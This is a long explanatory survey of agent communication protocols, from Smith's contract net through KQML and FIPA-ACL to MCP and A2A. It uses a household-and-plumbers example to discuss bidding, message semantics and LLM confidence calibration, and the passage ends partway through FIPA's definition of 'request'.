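# Agent communication protocols, from the contract net and FIPA to A2A

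## What an agent communication protocol has to settle

An agent communication protocol is a set of agreed rules that independently built programs use to find each other, request work, reply, and track the work until it ends. Computer scientists have designed such protocols since the 1970s. The earliest connected processors within a single experimental system, but by the 1990s designers wanted to connect programs from different laboratories and companies. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), work on this second wave peaked in 2003 as a share of computer science publications. Interest returned in late 2024. By then, large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, had made it practical to build assistants that act on loosely worded requests. The best known of the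 new protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google.

### Why two agents need agreed rules

An agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation and decides for itself how to carry out a request. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as any autonomous software that perceives its environment through inputs and acts on it through outputs to reach a goal. That definition arguably includes a thermostat's controller. The narrower one is more useful for communication because it draws attention to the two facts that cause most of the difficulty, that each agent acts for someone and that outsiders cannot predict exactly what it will do.

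If one programmer writes both agents, no standard is necessary. The programmer decides that a certain field holds a time in minutes, and both programs treat it that way. The system Smith built to test an early protocol, described in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), was close to this case. Its processors shared one simple language with a few predefined terms, such as TASK and TYPE, and whoever set up an application added other terms, such as SENSOR, for all of them.

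Agents with different owners have no such programmer. One firm's booking agent may expect a postcode and a job code, while another's expects a paragraph of plain English, and neither owner is likely to let a stranger look inside the program to find out. A2A's designers treat this as the normal situation. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* describes the agents as "opaque", and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a developer has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. One agent can therefore learn about another only from what the other publishes about itself and from its messages. A message is one self-contained communication from one agent to another. The receiver has to ask about or guess anything the rules leave open.

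A protocol reduces how much communicating programs have to guess. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a formal set of rules that specifies the format, sequence and meaning of the messages that programs exchange. Format is the easy part to settle, but two programs that agree on it can still misunderstand what one of them has promised.

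### The arithmetic of integration

The usual argument for a standard, meaning a published protocol that anyone may implement, is that it leaves less to build when many agents have to work together. If every pair of *n* agents has to work together and each pair needs its own custom connection, that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. With a standard, it takes *n* implementations, one per agent. Ten agents therefore need 45 connections or ten implementations, and a hundred agents need 4,950 connections or a hundred implementations. An online textbook chapter, *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, also notes that the number of custom connections grows with the square of the number of agents. It adds that each custom connection tends to expose details of one side's program to the other, often between companies that would rather keep them private.

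Forty-five is the maximum, since many agents have no need to communicate with each other, and the argument for a standard fails for small groups. If one household's assistant talks to three plumbers' agents, it needs three custom connections or four implementations of a standard, so the household would do better without the standard. In a town with 1,000 such households and 30 plumbers, connecting every household to every plumber would take 30,000 custom connections or 1,030 implementations. A standard would also reduce maintenance in the town, because without one, a plumber who changed software would break 1,000 connections.

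The case for MCP rests on the same arithmetic as the town example, with AI assistants in place of households and databases in place of plumbers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) starts from the complaint that every new data source needs its own custom implementation before an assistant can use it.

All of this assumes a single standard. Sander and colleagues compared nine actively maintained protocols and found that many of the available solutions overlap in what they do and cannot work with one another, and that none is yet universally accepted. Competing standards reduce the benefit of standardizing. If three of them divide the field and each of the ten agents supports all three to be safe, the number of implementations rises from ten to thirty. That is still below 45, but a much smaller reduction than a single standard would give.

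### A leak, an assistant and three plumbers

Suppose a homeowner finds a leak under the kitchen sink on Monday morning and tells an assistant, an agent running on a phone, to have it repaired by Friday for no more than $300. The assistant can reach agents that act for three local plumbers, A, B and C. Four different suppliers wrote the four agents, which have never dealt with one another before.

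Before anyone turns up with a wrench, the agents have to settle a surprising number of things:

1. Who is available? The assistant needs the addresses of the plumbers' agents and some sign of which ones are taking work this week. Smith called a version of this the "connection problem", and noted that it runs in both directions: plumber B, with an empty Thursday, is looking for a leak just as the household is looking for a plumber.
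2. What can each one do? Plumber A may fit bathrooms and never touch repairs. Plumber C may do repairs, but not in this part of town.
3. What does a message mean? Plumber B's agent replies with "$120". That could be a firm offer, a rough estimate, or the fee for coming to look, with the repair on top.
4. Who gets the job? B is cheaper and C can come sooner. Somebody has to compare the replies and choose, and the loser needs to hear about it so as to free the slot. Announcing the job and inviting bids is one way to organise this.
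5. How does the household follow progress? The repair may take days from booking to finish, and in that time B may run late, need a part, or have a question that only the owner can answer.
6. What does each side owe the other? If B accepts and never comes, or if the household cancels when B is already in the van, it matters what each had undertaken to do and on what conditions.
7. Who authorised whom? B's agent has reason to check that a real customer stands behind the request and has approved the spending. The household has the same reason to check that the agent calling itself B's really works for B.

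The designers of the well-known protocols each addressed only some of these questions. Smith concentrated on how a processor with a task finds an idle one and how the two agree on the work. He said little about debts and permissions, since every processor belonged to one problem-solving system and worked toward the same answer. In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) borrowed a division from linguistics, arguing that agents need a common syntax (how to write an expression), semantics (what it means) and pragmatics, by which they meant knowing whom to talk to, how to find them, and how to start and keep up an exchange. KQML itself dealt mainly with pragmatics.

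The A2A Project lists a different set of features for its protocol: a shared message format, ways for agents to advertise what they can do, a procedure for starting and tracking a task, support for several kinds of content, and principles for security. These cover a good deal of what the household needs, but they include no rule for choosing between B and C and don't define what B owes after accepting. Two agents that fully comply with A2A may still have to settle these matters by other means. This need not be a defect, since a narrow standard is easier to implement and households differ in what they want. One may care about price, and another only about the day.

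### Layers of agreement

Agents can also agree at one level and fail at another, and much confusion about what a given protocol does comes from running the levels together. Here is a request that the assistant might send to plumber B, in an invented format that belongs to no actual protocol:

```
{
  "type": "request",
  "sender": "household-assistant",
  "receiver": "plumber-b",
  "ontology": "home-repair",
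  "content": { "job": "leak", "room": "kitchen", "day": "Friday" }
}
```

The transport is whatever carries this text from the phone to plumber B's computer. Today that is usually HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, which web browsers also use to request and receive pages. HTTP would carry a poem or a bank statement in the same way. In 1980, Smith distinguished low-level protocols, which move streams of bits reliably between machines regardless of what the bits mean, from high-level protocols, which supply the interpretation.

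The protocol also has to settle the message format. The braces, quotation marks and colons above belong to JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common way of writing data as text in which each value has a label. A program that reads JSON can pick out the value labelled "day" even if nothing in the program defines what a day is.

The message type specifies what kind of act the message performs, in this case a request. If the type were "inform", the same content might report a leak that the household has already dealt with, in which case plumber B should not come.

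The content is what the request is about: the leak, the kitchen and Friday. To read it as the sender intended, the receiver must understand the terms the same way the sender does. One way to ensure this is to use an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines what the terms in a message refer to. A home-repair ontology might define "day" as the day by which the work must be finished. Without such a rule, plumber B's agent could reasonably take it as the day to start.

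The rules of conversation govern which messages may follow which, so they do not appear in any single message. After a request, plumber B's agent might be allowed to accept, refuse or ask a question, but not to report the job done before accepting it. Software can enforce such rules. Ghumare explains that in version 1.0 of A2A, an agent triggers an error if it answers with a tracked task and then sends a free-standing reply, whereas the previous version raised no error.

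KQML's designers kept most of these layers separate. In one example, an agent asks for the price of IBM shares using the message type "ask-one", which requests a single answer; "ask-all" would request every answer. Separate fields hold the question itself, the name of the language it is written in, and the ontology it relies on, here a vocabulary for New York Stock Exchange prices. KQML software ignored the content except to find where it began and ended. Finin and colleagues could therefore report implementations that ran over email, HTTP and several other transports. A2A makes a similar separation at a lower level. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the data structures first, then the operations that agents must support, and then how to express those operations in each of three technical forms, so that a new form can be added without changing the rest.

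Separating the layers also helps explain a disagreement within one press release. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model", but in the same release Luca Muscariello, an engineer at the networking company Cisco, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and sees richer semantics as work still to be done. Both descriptions are defensible. A2A defines its own terms, so two agents agree on what it means for a task to be completed or rejected, but it does not define "leak" or "$120", which travel inside the message as text or data.

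Petrova and colleagues argue that the new protocols differ from the old in where interpretation happens. Earlier designers put it in the agent platform, and later in carefully labelled data. Now the language model at each end does it. This means a plumbing agent can join before any committee has agreed on a vocabulary for plumbing. The risk is that two models interpret the same sentence differently and neither program reports an error, because the message passes every check the software can make.

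### From the contract net to A2A

Five names recur throughout the subject, in this order:

- Smith (1977), in *The Contract Net*, introduced the protocol that he specified at length in 1980, in which one processor announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it.
- Finin, McKay and Fritzson (1992), in *An Overview of KQML*, described the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, a product of research that the US defence agency DARPA sponsored, which marks each message with the kind of act it performs.
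- In August 1996 FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, began work as a non-profit body registered in Geneva, and its specifications came to include a message language of its own, FIPA-ACL.
- On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released MCP, which connects AI assistants to outside tools and sources of data.
- On 9 April 2025 Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, presented Google's protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, which reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026.

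## Assigning work by announcement and bid: the contract net

The contract net is the oldest of these protocols, and it deals mainly with who gets the job. The procedure is much like phoning several businesses for quotes.

### The connection problem

Smith's processors shared no memory and had no central controller. New tasks arose during the work, so nobody could assign them all in advance. The connection problem is to match tasks with idle processors. A good solution balances the load, so that no processor is idle while another has a queue. It also maintains what Smith called focus, which means picking the tasks worth doing and the procedures best suited to them. Focus mattered because AI programs of the time generated many tasks that led nowhere.

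Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, rejected a central dispatcher because requests would pile up faster than it could answer them, and because its failure would stop the whole system. An experimental network of the early 1970s, the Distributed Computing System, already used bidding, but its announcements gave only the name of a process and the memory it needed, and its bids gave only the spare memory on offer. Smith wanted messages that could carry any information relevant to the task, such as a machine's location and instruments.

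### What the messages contain

The processor that announces a task is its manager, and the processor that wins the contract for it is the contractor. Each role applies only to that contract, so a processor can manage one task while it is the contractor for another.

The manager starts with a task announcement, which it can send to every processor, to a chosen group or to just one. The announcement has four main fields:

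- The eligibility specification lists the conditions a bidder must meet. For the leak, these might be that the plumber does repairs and works in this part of town.
- The task abstraction describes the job briefly, so that a bidder can rank it against other jobs on offer. "Leak under a kitchen sink" would do.
- The bid specification sets out what a bid must contain, here a price and a day.
- The expiration time is the deadline for bids, say noon on Monday.

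Much of this design exists to reduce message traffic. The eligibility specification keeps unsuitable agents from bidding, the abstraction is shorter than a full task description, and the bid specification saves bidders from listing everything they can do.

A bid supplies the information the manager asked for. It can also list what the bidder would need to do the job, such as software, which the manager then sends with the award. The award contains the full details of the task. In Smith's example, processor 25 announces that it needs sensor readings from area A. Processor 42 bids with its position and a list of its three sensors, and the award specifies which two to use.

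The contractor can send interim reports on partial results during the work, and it sends a final report at the end. The manager can cancel the contract by sending a termination message, and the contractor then stops work and ends any subcontracts.

A manager that has already chosen a processor can skip the bidding and send it a directed award, which the processor accepts or refuses with a reason. When nearly every processor is busy, most announcements go unanswered and clog the channel, so an idle processor can instead send a "node available" message describing its abilities and the kind of task it is looking for. A manager with a matching task replies with a directed award. A manager that gets no bids can demand an immediate response to find out whether the other processors are busy, are ineligible or prefer other tasks. It can then try again later if they are busy, or relax its conditions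 if they are ineligible.

### Choice on both sides

Smith described the outcome as mutual selection, because bidders choose among announcements before managers choose among bids. In the sensor example, managers need sensors of several types, spread evenly over their area, while sensor processors favor the nearest manager because communication over short distances is more reliable. Each sensor processor therefore collects announcements, waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline and bids for that manager's task. The manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area. Each side chooses without needing the other's criteria, and either can wait if no announcement or bid is good enough.

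A contractor can also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too. Smith (1980) illustrated this in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* with the N queens puzzle, placing N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another. The first processor generates the N boards that have one queen in the first column and announces each as a separate task. Each winner adds a queen in the second column and announces the boards that result. Solutions pass back up the chain of managers, and once a manager has enough of them, it terminates the work below it. Any processor with the right procedure can do these tasks equally well, so the manager takes the first bidder.

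The same paper works out when all this subcontracting pays. Suppose the processors have to search every branch of a tree in which each position leads to *b* others, down to depth *d*. If enough processors are free, the search runs faster than on a single processor by a factor of about

*S* = (*n* − 1) / (*bd* + (*d* − 1)*C*)

where *n* is the number of positions in the tree, and *C* is the time it takes to hand a task to another processor divided by the time it takes to generate one new position. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 6 there are 1,093 positions. If handing over a task costs no time, the search runs 61 times faster. If it takes as long as generating one position, the factor is 47, and if it takes ten times as long, only 16. Contracting out therefore suits large tasks, and is a poor way to get small sums done.

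### The sensing demonstration

Davis and Smith demonstrated the protocol most fully in a simulation of the kind of traffic surveillance that ship or aircraft controllers need. Processors at fixed points across a large region, some with sensors and others with computing power, had to work together to keep a live map of the vehicles passing through.

One processor, the monitor, first announced an area-mapping task to a group of candidates. It knew their names but not their positions, so it used the positions in their bids to divide up the region. Each area contractor then announced the task of assembling related signals into groups, and the winners announced the task of collecting the signals. Data flowed back from signals to groups to vehicles to area maps, and finally to the monitor's overall map. When a new group of signals appeared, the area contractor first asked the contractors already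 following vehicles whether the group belonged to one of theirs. If not, it contracted out the task of following the new vehicle.

The demonstration showed that a network can organise itself this way. The same start-up procedure works for a wide range of numbers and positions of processors, without anyone redrawing the plan each time. But the demonstration is thin evidence of performance. Davis and Smith admitted to "carefully chosen (and occasionally atypical) assumptions", which let them show many features in one short example, and they assumed the low-level signal processing instead of building it. They gave no timings, message counts or comparison with a central dispatcher, so the simulation doesn't show whether bidding beat a simpler method.

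### Three bids for one leak

Suppose the household's assistant announces the leak on Monday morning and all three plumbers' agents bid:

| Plumber | Price | Day |
|---|---|---|
| A | $70 | Friday |
| B | $90 | Thursday |
| C | $120 | Today (Monday) |

All three bids meet the homeowner's limits of $300 and Friday. The winner depends on the manager's selection rule, which Smith left to whoever sets up the application. If the assistant takes the lowest price, A gets the job. If it takes the earliest day, C does. If the homeowner is away on Friday and wants the cheapest repair before then, B gets the job.

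Smith's manager can also award the job before the deadline, as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If "satisfactory" means under $300 and by Friday, the first bid to meet those terms wins, so C could get the job at $120 a second before A offers to do it for $70.

A more careful assistant might put a price on waiting. If each day of delay costs the household *w* dollars in mopping and annoyance, A's bid costs 70 + 4*w*, B's costs 90 + 3*w*, and C's costs 120. A wins if *w* is below $12.50, and C wins if it is above. B never wins, because it beats C only when a day's delay costs less than $10, and at that rate A is cheaper than both. Yet B is the obvious choice for a homeowner who needs the repair by Thursday, so a scoring formula that looks like a technical detail can exclude a plumber who would suit some customers best.

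### FIPA's version

FIPA's *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (2002) kept Smith's outline and gave each step a standard message type. The manager, now called the "initiator", sends a call for proposals that states the task and any conditions. Each recipient answers with "propose", adding its own conditions such as a price or a time, or with "refuse". After the deadline, the initiator sends "accept-proposal" to the bidders it has chosen and "reject-proposal" to the others. It may choose several bidders or none. A contractor that finishes the task sends "inform", with the result if there is one, and one that cannot finish sends "failure".

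For the leak, that makes ten messages: three calls, three proposals, one acceptance, two rejections and one final report. Smith's protocol would need eight if the assistant had to send its announcement to each plumber separately, because Smith left out rejections to reduce traffic. But plumber B is holding Thursday open, so a rejection is useful enough to justify the extra message.

FIPA also made the deadline stricter. The initiator automatically rejects a late proposal, whereas Smith considered a late bid at worst a missed chance of a better contractor. Every message carries a conversation identifier, a recipient can reply "not-understood" at any point, and the initiator can cancel. An iterated version allows several rounds, so the assistant could go back to A and B for a better offer for Wednesday.

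Once the initiator accepts a proposal, the bidder is committed to doing the work. But the standard explicitly leaves out the effects of cancellation and abnormal endings, and it sets no penalty for leaving a contract. Later work on commitments took up the question of penalties.

### Where bidding runs into trouble

The number of messages grows quickly. In the town with 1,000 households and 30 plumbers, announcing one job to every plumber can take 91 messages under FIPA's rules: 30 calls, 30 proposals, 30 acceptances or rejections, and a final report. If a hard frost bursts a pipe in every household in the same week, the total can reach 91,000 messages, and each plumber's agent has 1,000 calls to read. A household that goes straight to its usual plumber needs only a directed award, an acceptance and a report.

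For agents built on language models, message length hardly matters. In tests described in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), attaching a contract to a task message lengthened it from 972 bytes to 1,497. Checking a result against the contract's deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second, while a model takes between half a second and five seconds to respond. The expense now comes from preparing bids, since thirty plumbers' agents may each run a model to study a job that only one of them will get.

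Bidding for several tasks at once causes a different problem. Smith's bids are binding, so a processor may win more work than it can do at once, and the extra contracts wait in a queue. That delay is tolerable for a processor, but a plumber who promises Thursday to three households will let two of them down. Smith considered letting winners refuse an award, which would add at least one message per contract, and limiting each processor to one bid at a time, which would leave it idle while it waited for an answer. He settled for the queue but called his choices tentative.

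An early award can also prevent a better one. Davis and Smith gave an example with two managers and two contractors, which can be adapted to households and plumbers. Suppose our household rates B's bid at 0.9 and A's at 0.8, while a neighbour rates B at 0.8 and A at 0.2. If our household chooses first, it takes B and leaves the neighbour with A, for a combined score of 1.1. If it took A instead, the neighbour could take B, and the combined score would be 1.6. To find the better match, the managers would have to exchange their ratings before every award, and the design was largely meant to avoid such traffic. Davis and Smith reported that these mismatches did no serious harm in a small set of experiments, but they gave no figures.

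The contract net also has no protection against false bids. Davis and Smith designed it for processors that were entirely willing to help one another, so they had no need to check whether a bid was true. Plumbers compete for paid work, which gives them a reason to lie. An agent that promises to do a job on Thursday but plans to do it on Saturday can win the job from an honest one.

### Bidding at marginal cost

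How much should an agent bid? The standard protocol leaves this open, as Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, points out. Sandholm (1993) proposed a rule: bid the amount that the extra work would add to your own costs. If *f*(*T*) is the lowest cost at which an agent can carry out a set of tasks *T*, the marginal cost of adding new tasks *N* to its current ones is

*c*(add) = *f*(*T* + *N*) − *f*(*T*)

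The bidder calculates how much the tasks would add to its costs. If plumber B's Thursday round costs $310 without the leak and $400 with it, B should bid $90. The manager calculates how much it would save by giving the tasks away. If that saving is more than the bidder's added cost, both can gain from a deal.

The amount a job adds to a bidder's costs can also depend on its other pending bids. Suppose B is waiting to hear about a second job. If that job is next door to the leak, B's van will be in the street anyway, and the leak might add only $50. If it is across town and fills the day, the leak might mean overtime and add $140. Sandholm called bidding the low figure opportunistic and bidding the high one safe. His own program simply assumed that an agent would win none of its pending bids. This was quick to calculate, but because bids were binding, an agent sometimes had to take on work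 at a loss.

Sandholm tested the method on a week's real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland, three from one company and two from another. Each centre's agent first planned its own routes and then traded deliveries with the others. Transport costs fell considerably. When agents handled one announcement and one bid at a time, every centre's costs fell steadily. Allowing several announcements and bids to be pending at once brought costs down in fewer rounds of negotiation, though an individual centre's costs sometimes rose along the way.

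The trial also dealt with several of the contract net's weaknesses. Losing bidders received a message that freed them from their bids. A centre could pass on deliveries it had won, so a poor early award was not final. Announcements flooded the network at first because each pending bid made the next one slower to work out. Sandholm solved this by having agents ignore announcements older than a set limit. He also let agents trade deliveries in bundles. If a truck makes two stops in the same village, it still has to make the trip when only one is given away, so almost all the saving comes from trading both together.

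Sandholm's marginal-cost bidding rule does not stop agents from overstating their costs, however. In the trial, the price of each contract was halfway between the manager's maximum and the bid, so an agent that overstated its costs by $10 and still won would have earned an extra $5.

### Bids from language models

A language model that misjudges its own abilities can submit a false bid without intending to deceive. *COALESCE* (2025), a proposal for outsourcing work among language-model agents, notes that their bids are difficult to compare because their skills are hard to quantify and their results vary. Developers are adapting the contract net despite these problems. A2A has no bidding step, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code for a manager that announces tasks to agents listed by their Agent Cards, the files in which A2A agents describe themselves, and gives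 them ten seconds to bid. Each bid should state the expected completion time, the resources needed and the bidder's confidence.

That confidence figure is unreliable. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict whether they could solve each of 93 programming tasks, then compared the predictions with actual results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but their average predicted success rates were 92.9% and 63.2%, respectively.

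Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the predictions into bids. Each bid was the payment at which a model would expect to break even, given its token costs and a $2 penalty for failure. A bid won if it was below a random limit between $0 and $1. Ignoring token costs, a model that is 92.9% sure of success breaks even at about 15 cents, while one that is 63.2% sure must bid $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work.

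In a live trial on 50 of the tasks, a market of all six models solved 29, against 24 for GPT-5.2 alone, and used about a third more tokens. The market could also pass a failed task to a different model, an advantage unrelated to bidding. When Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the bidding with a dispatcher (GPT-5.2-pro, one of the six models), the group solved 27 tasks, while a rerun of the market solved 23. The market's score differed by six tasks between two runs of the same set-up, so none of these gaps proves much, but the results give no sign that bidding beat a competent dispatcher. Giving each bidder a summary of its past record raised the market's score to 28, which is encouraging but within the variation between runs.

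Correcting the bids looks more promising. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, split questions into steps and auctioned each step between two models, with bids based on confidence minus a charge for cost. They ran the auction once with the models' raw confidence and once with figures adjusted for how often each model had been right on similar tasks. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, adjusted confidence |
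|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming, subproblems) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers, strict score) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests with raw confidence, but better on all five with adjusted confidence. The gain on SciCode is tiny, though, and AIME has only 30 problems. The MMLU-Pro score also overstates the auction's effect, because splitting the questions into steps without an auction brought the score to 70.0. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7, or to 71.9 when the system was told which of its earlier answers were correct. The gain on SPIQA is the most convincing, because one model was better at finding the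 relevant material and the other at strict reasoning about it.

The adjustment works because one operator can see every model's past results. A household dealing with three strangers' agents has no such record unless somebody collects one. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a shared reputation score to provide it. In its simulation of 20 agents and 100 tasks over 50 rounds, a few agents dominated at first, but the work spread more evenly as reputations built up.

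*MarketBench* and *Agora* also dropped the half of Smith's mutual selection in which bidders choose their jobs. Fradkin and Krishnan required every model to bid on every task, and Zhou and colleagues asked every eligible model for a confidence figure. Unlike Smith's sensor processors, the models in these trials could not pass over a job and wait for one that suited them better.

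## Message types and their meaning: KQML and FIPA-ACL

Under FIPA's version of the contract net, plumber B's agent has to label its bid "propose". The label helps only if B's agent and the household's assistant agree on what "propose" means. An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of such labels with defined meanings. The two main ones are KQML and FIPA-ACL, and in the 1990s researchers argued more about how to define the labels than about any other part of these languages.

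### Speaking as a way of acting

Both languages draw on speech-act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action. A plumber who says "I promise to come on Thursday" is making a promise, not describing one. In *Speech Acts* (1969), which FIPA's designers cited, the philosopher John Searle separated the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. "You will come on Thursday" can be a prediction, an order or, in the right tone, a question.

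People usually infer the force of a message from the situation. If a homeowner tells a plumber who is packing up that the tap is still dripping, most plumbers will take this as a request to fix it, though the homeowner has only stated a fact. Programs in the 1990s could not reliably make that inference, so ACL designers put the force in a separate field, the performative.

Computer scientists added the idea that a program can plan what to say in the same way as it plans what to do. A planning program chooses an action by looking at the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes that follow. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) show how Cohen and Perrault applied this to requests in 1979. The speaker must want the action done, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer thinks so too. The only effect of the request is that the hearer learns what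 the speaker wants. It doesn't guarantee that the hearer will act, because a speaker cannot generally force a state of mind on anyone.

### KQML's three layers

KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme that DARPA started around 1990 to help programs share what they knew. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *Agent Communication Languages*, explain that its members pictured each program as a store of facts. A message expressed an attitude towards a fact, such as asserting it or wondering about it. In KQML, the household's assistant could ask plumber B's price like this:

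```
(ask-one
  :sender      household-assistant
  :receiver    plumber-b
  :reply-with  question-1
  :language    LPROLOG
  :ontology    home-repair
  :content     (PRICE kitchen-leak ?price))
```

The message has three layers:

- The content layer is the question itself, in whatever language the two programs share.
- The communication layer names the sender and the receiver, and gives a label ("question-1") for the reply to quote.
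- The message layer holds the performative, together with the names of the content's language and ontology.

The labels in the message layer let KQML software route a message while ignoring its content.

The performatives that matter most here are these:

| Performative | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| ask-one, ask-all | Asks for one answer, or for every answer |
| tell | States something, often in reply to a question |
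| subscribe | Asks for updates when an answer changes |
| error, sorry | Reports that it could not deal with a message |
| broker, recommend, recruit | Asks a go-between for help in reaching other agents |

An agent could support just one or two of these performatives, and a group of agents could add others if they agreed on the meaning. An agent that used a standard performative was supposed to follow its standard meaning, but for KQML's first few years those meanings were described only informally and incompletely. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether "tell" required the sender to believe what it said, and both still call their software KQML.

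Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque were among the critics. Labrou and colleagues report that Cohen objected even to the word "performative", which in philosophy means an utterance that succeeds just because someone says it. "I hereby request a repair" is a request, but nobody can answer a question by saying "I hereby answer it". This criticism led to an alternative view, in which a message is an attempt to communicate and the agents involved form a temporary team to make it succeed.

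Labrou and Finin responded by defining each performative through conditions that must hold before and after it. Under their definition of "tell", the sender must believe the statement and must know that the receiver wants to decide whether to believe it. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes it. The definition is precise, but it rules out volunteering information, a problem that an informal description would have hidden. If B's van breaks down on Thursday morning, B's agent cannot "tell" the household about the delay unless the household has asked. Labrou and colleagues suggested adding a separate performative, "proactive-tell", which requires only that the sender believe the statement.

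### One FIPA-ACL message, field by field

FIPA wanted formal definitions from the start. It based its language on ARCOL, which *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* offered for standardisation along with three protocols for cooperative reactions. FIPA later replaced its original notation with KQML's to make switching easier, so messages in the two languages look alike apart from the names of the performatives.

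In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) lists thirteen fields. B's bid of $90 for Thursday could fill them as follows, with the content in plain English for readability:

| Field | Value in B's bid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | propose | The kind of act |
| sender | plumber-b | The agent performing the act |
| receiver | household-assistant | The agent or agents it is meant for |
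| reply-to | plumber-b-bookings | Where later messages should go, if not to the sender |
| content | Repair the kitchen leak on Thursday, if the price is $90 | What the act is about |
| language | fipa-sl | The formal language of the content |
| encoding | (left out) | How the content is encoded; the message's envelope gives this otherwise |
| ontology | home-repair | The vocabulary that defines "leak" and "price" |
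| protocol | fipa-contract-net | The rules of conversation in force |
| conversation-id | household-leak-1 | A unique label shared by all messages in this conversation |
| reply-with | bid-b | A label for the household's answer to quote |
| in-reply-to | call-b | The label of the call that B is answering |
| reply-by | Monday, 3 p.m. | When B would like the next message at the latest |

These fields resolve most of the ambiguity in a bare "$90". The performative shows that B is making an offer, since a rough estimate would be an "inform" about the likely price. The ontology can specify that "price" covers the whole repair, not just the visit.

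FIPA-ACL requires only the performative in a message. FIPA let agents leave out anything the receiver could infer, but set no rules for the inference and warned that agents relying on it might fail to work together. It called having an agent work out each message from the formal definitions alone "an extremely ambitious undertaking", and advised developers to use a fixed conversation pattern such as the contract net instead.

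### What "inform" and "request" mean

Those definitions are in a companion document, the *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002), which covers 22 message types. Four are basic (inform, request, confirm and disconfirm), and FIPA built the rest largely out of them. An agent has to support only "not-understood", but if it uses any other type, it must follow that type's definition.

FIPA gives each type a feasibility precondition (FP), which must hold before an agent sends the message, and a rational effect (RE), which is what the sender hopes to achieve. The formulas use a few symbols:

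- Bᵢφ: agent *i* believes the statement φ.
- Uᵢφ: *i* is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely true than false.
- Iᵢφ: *i* intends to bring φ about.
- Bifⱼφ: *j* believes either that φ is true or that it is false. Uifⱼφ is the same for leaning one way or the other.
- Done(*a*): action *a* has just taken place.

The definition of "inform" is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
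  RE:  Bⱼφ
```

Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of φ only if *i* believes φ and does not believe that *j* already has a view on it. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ. For example, B's agent must believe that the leak is fixed to inform the household that it is. The household may conclude that B's agent believes this and wants the household to believe it too. Whether the household does believe it depends on how far it trusts B.

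The second half of the precondition only stops the sender from passing on something if it thinks the receiver already has a view on it. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver knows. If the sender thinks the receiver is leaning towards φ but unsure, it should use "confirm", and if it wants to correct a mistaken belief, it should use "disconfirm". FIPA designed the conditions so that no two of these types fit the same case, but some cases fit none of them. For example, if the assistant wants to remind B's agent on Wednesday about Thursday's visit, and believes that B's agent remembers it perfectly well, none of the three types allows the reminder.

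KQML's "tell" lets the receiver know only what the sender believes, while FIPA's "inform" is supposed to change the receiver's own belief about the matter. Labrou and colleagues concluded that exact translation between the two languages was not generally possible, even though their messages looked the same.

For "request", the definition in the main text of FIPA's specification is:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
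  FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)
  RE:  Done(a)
```

The first condition brings in any preconditions of the action *a* that concern *i*'s state of mind. A plumbing repair would normally have none, but they matter when the requested action is another message. For example, a question is a request to be informed, so the assistant may ask whether a part has arrived only if it doesn't already know. The second condition is that *i* believes *j* is the one who would perform *a*, and the third is that *i* does not believe *j* already intends to do it. The intended effect of the request is that *j* has done *a*.

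An annex to the same specification gives a different last condition:

```
Bᵢ ¬PGⱼ Done(a)
```

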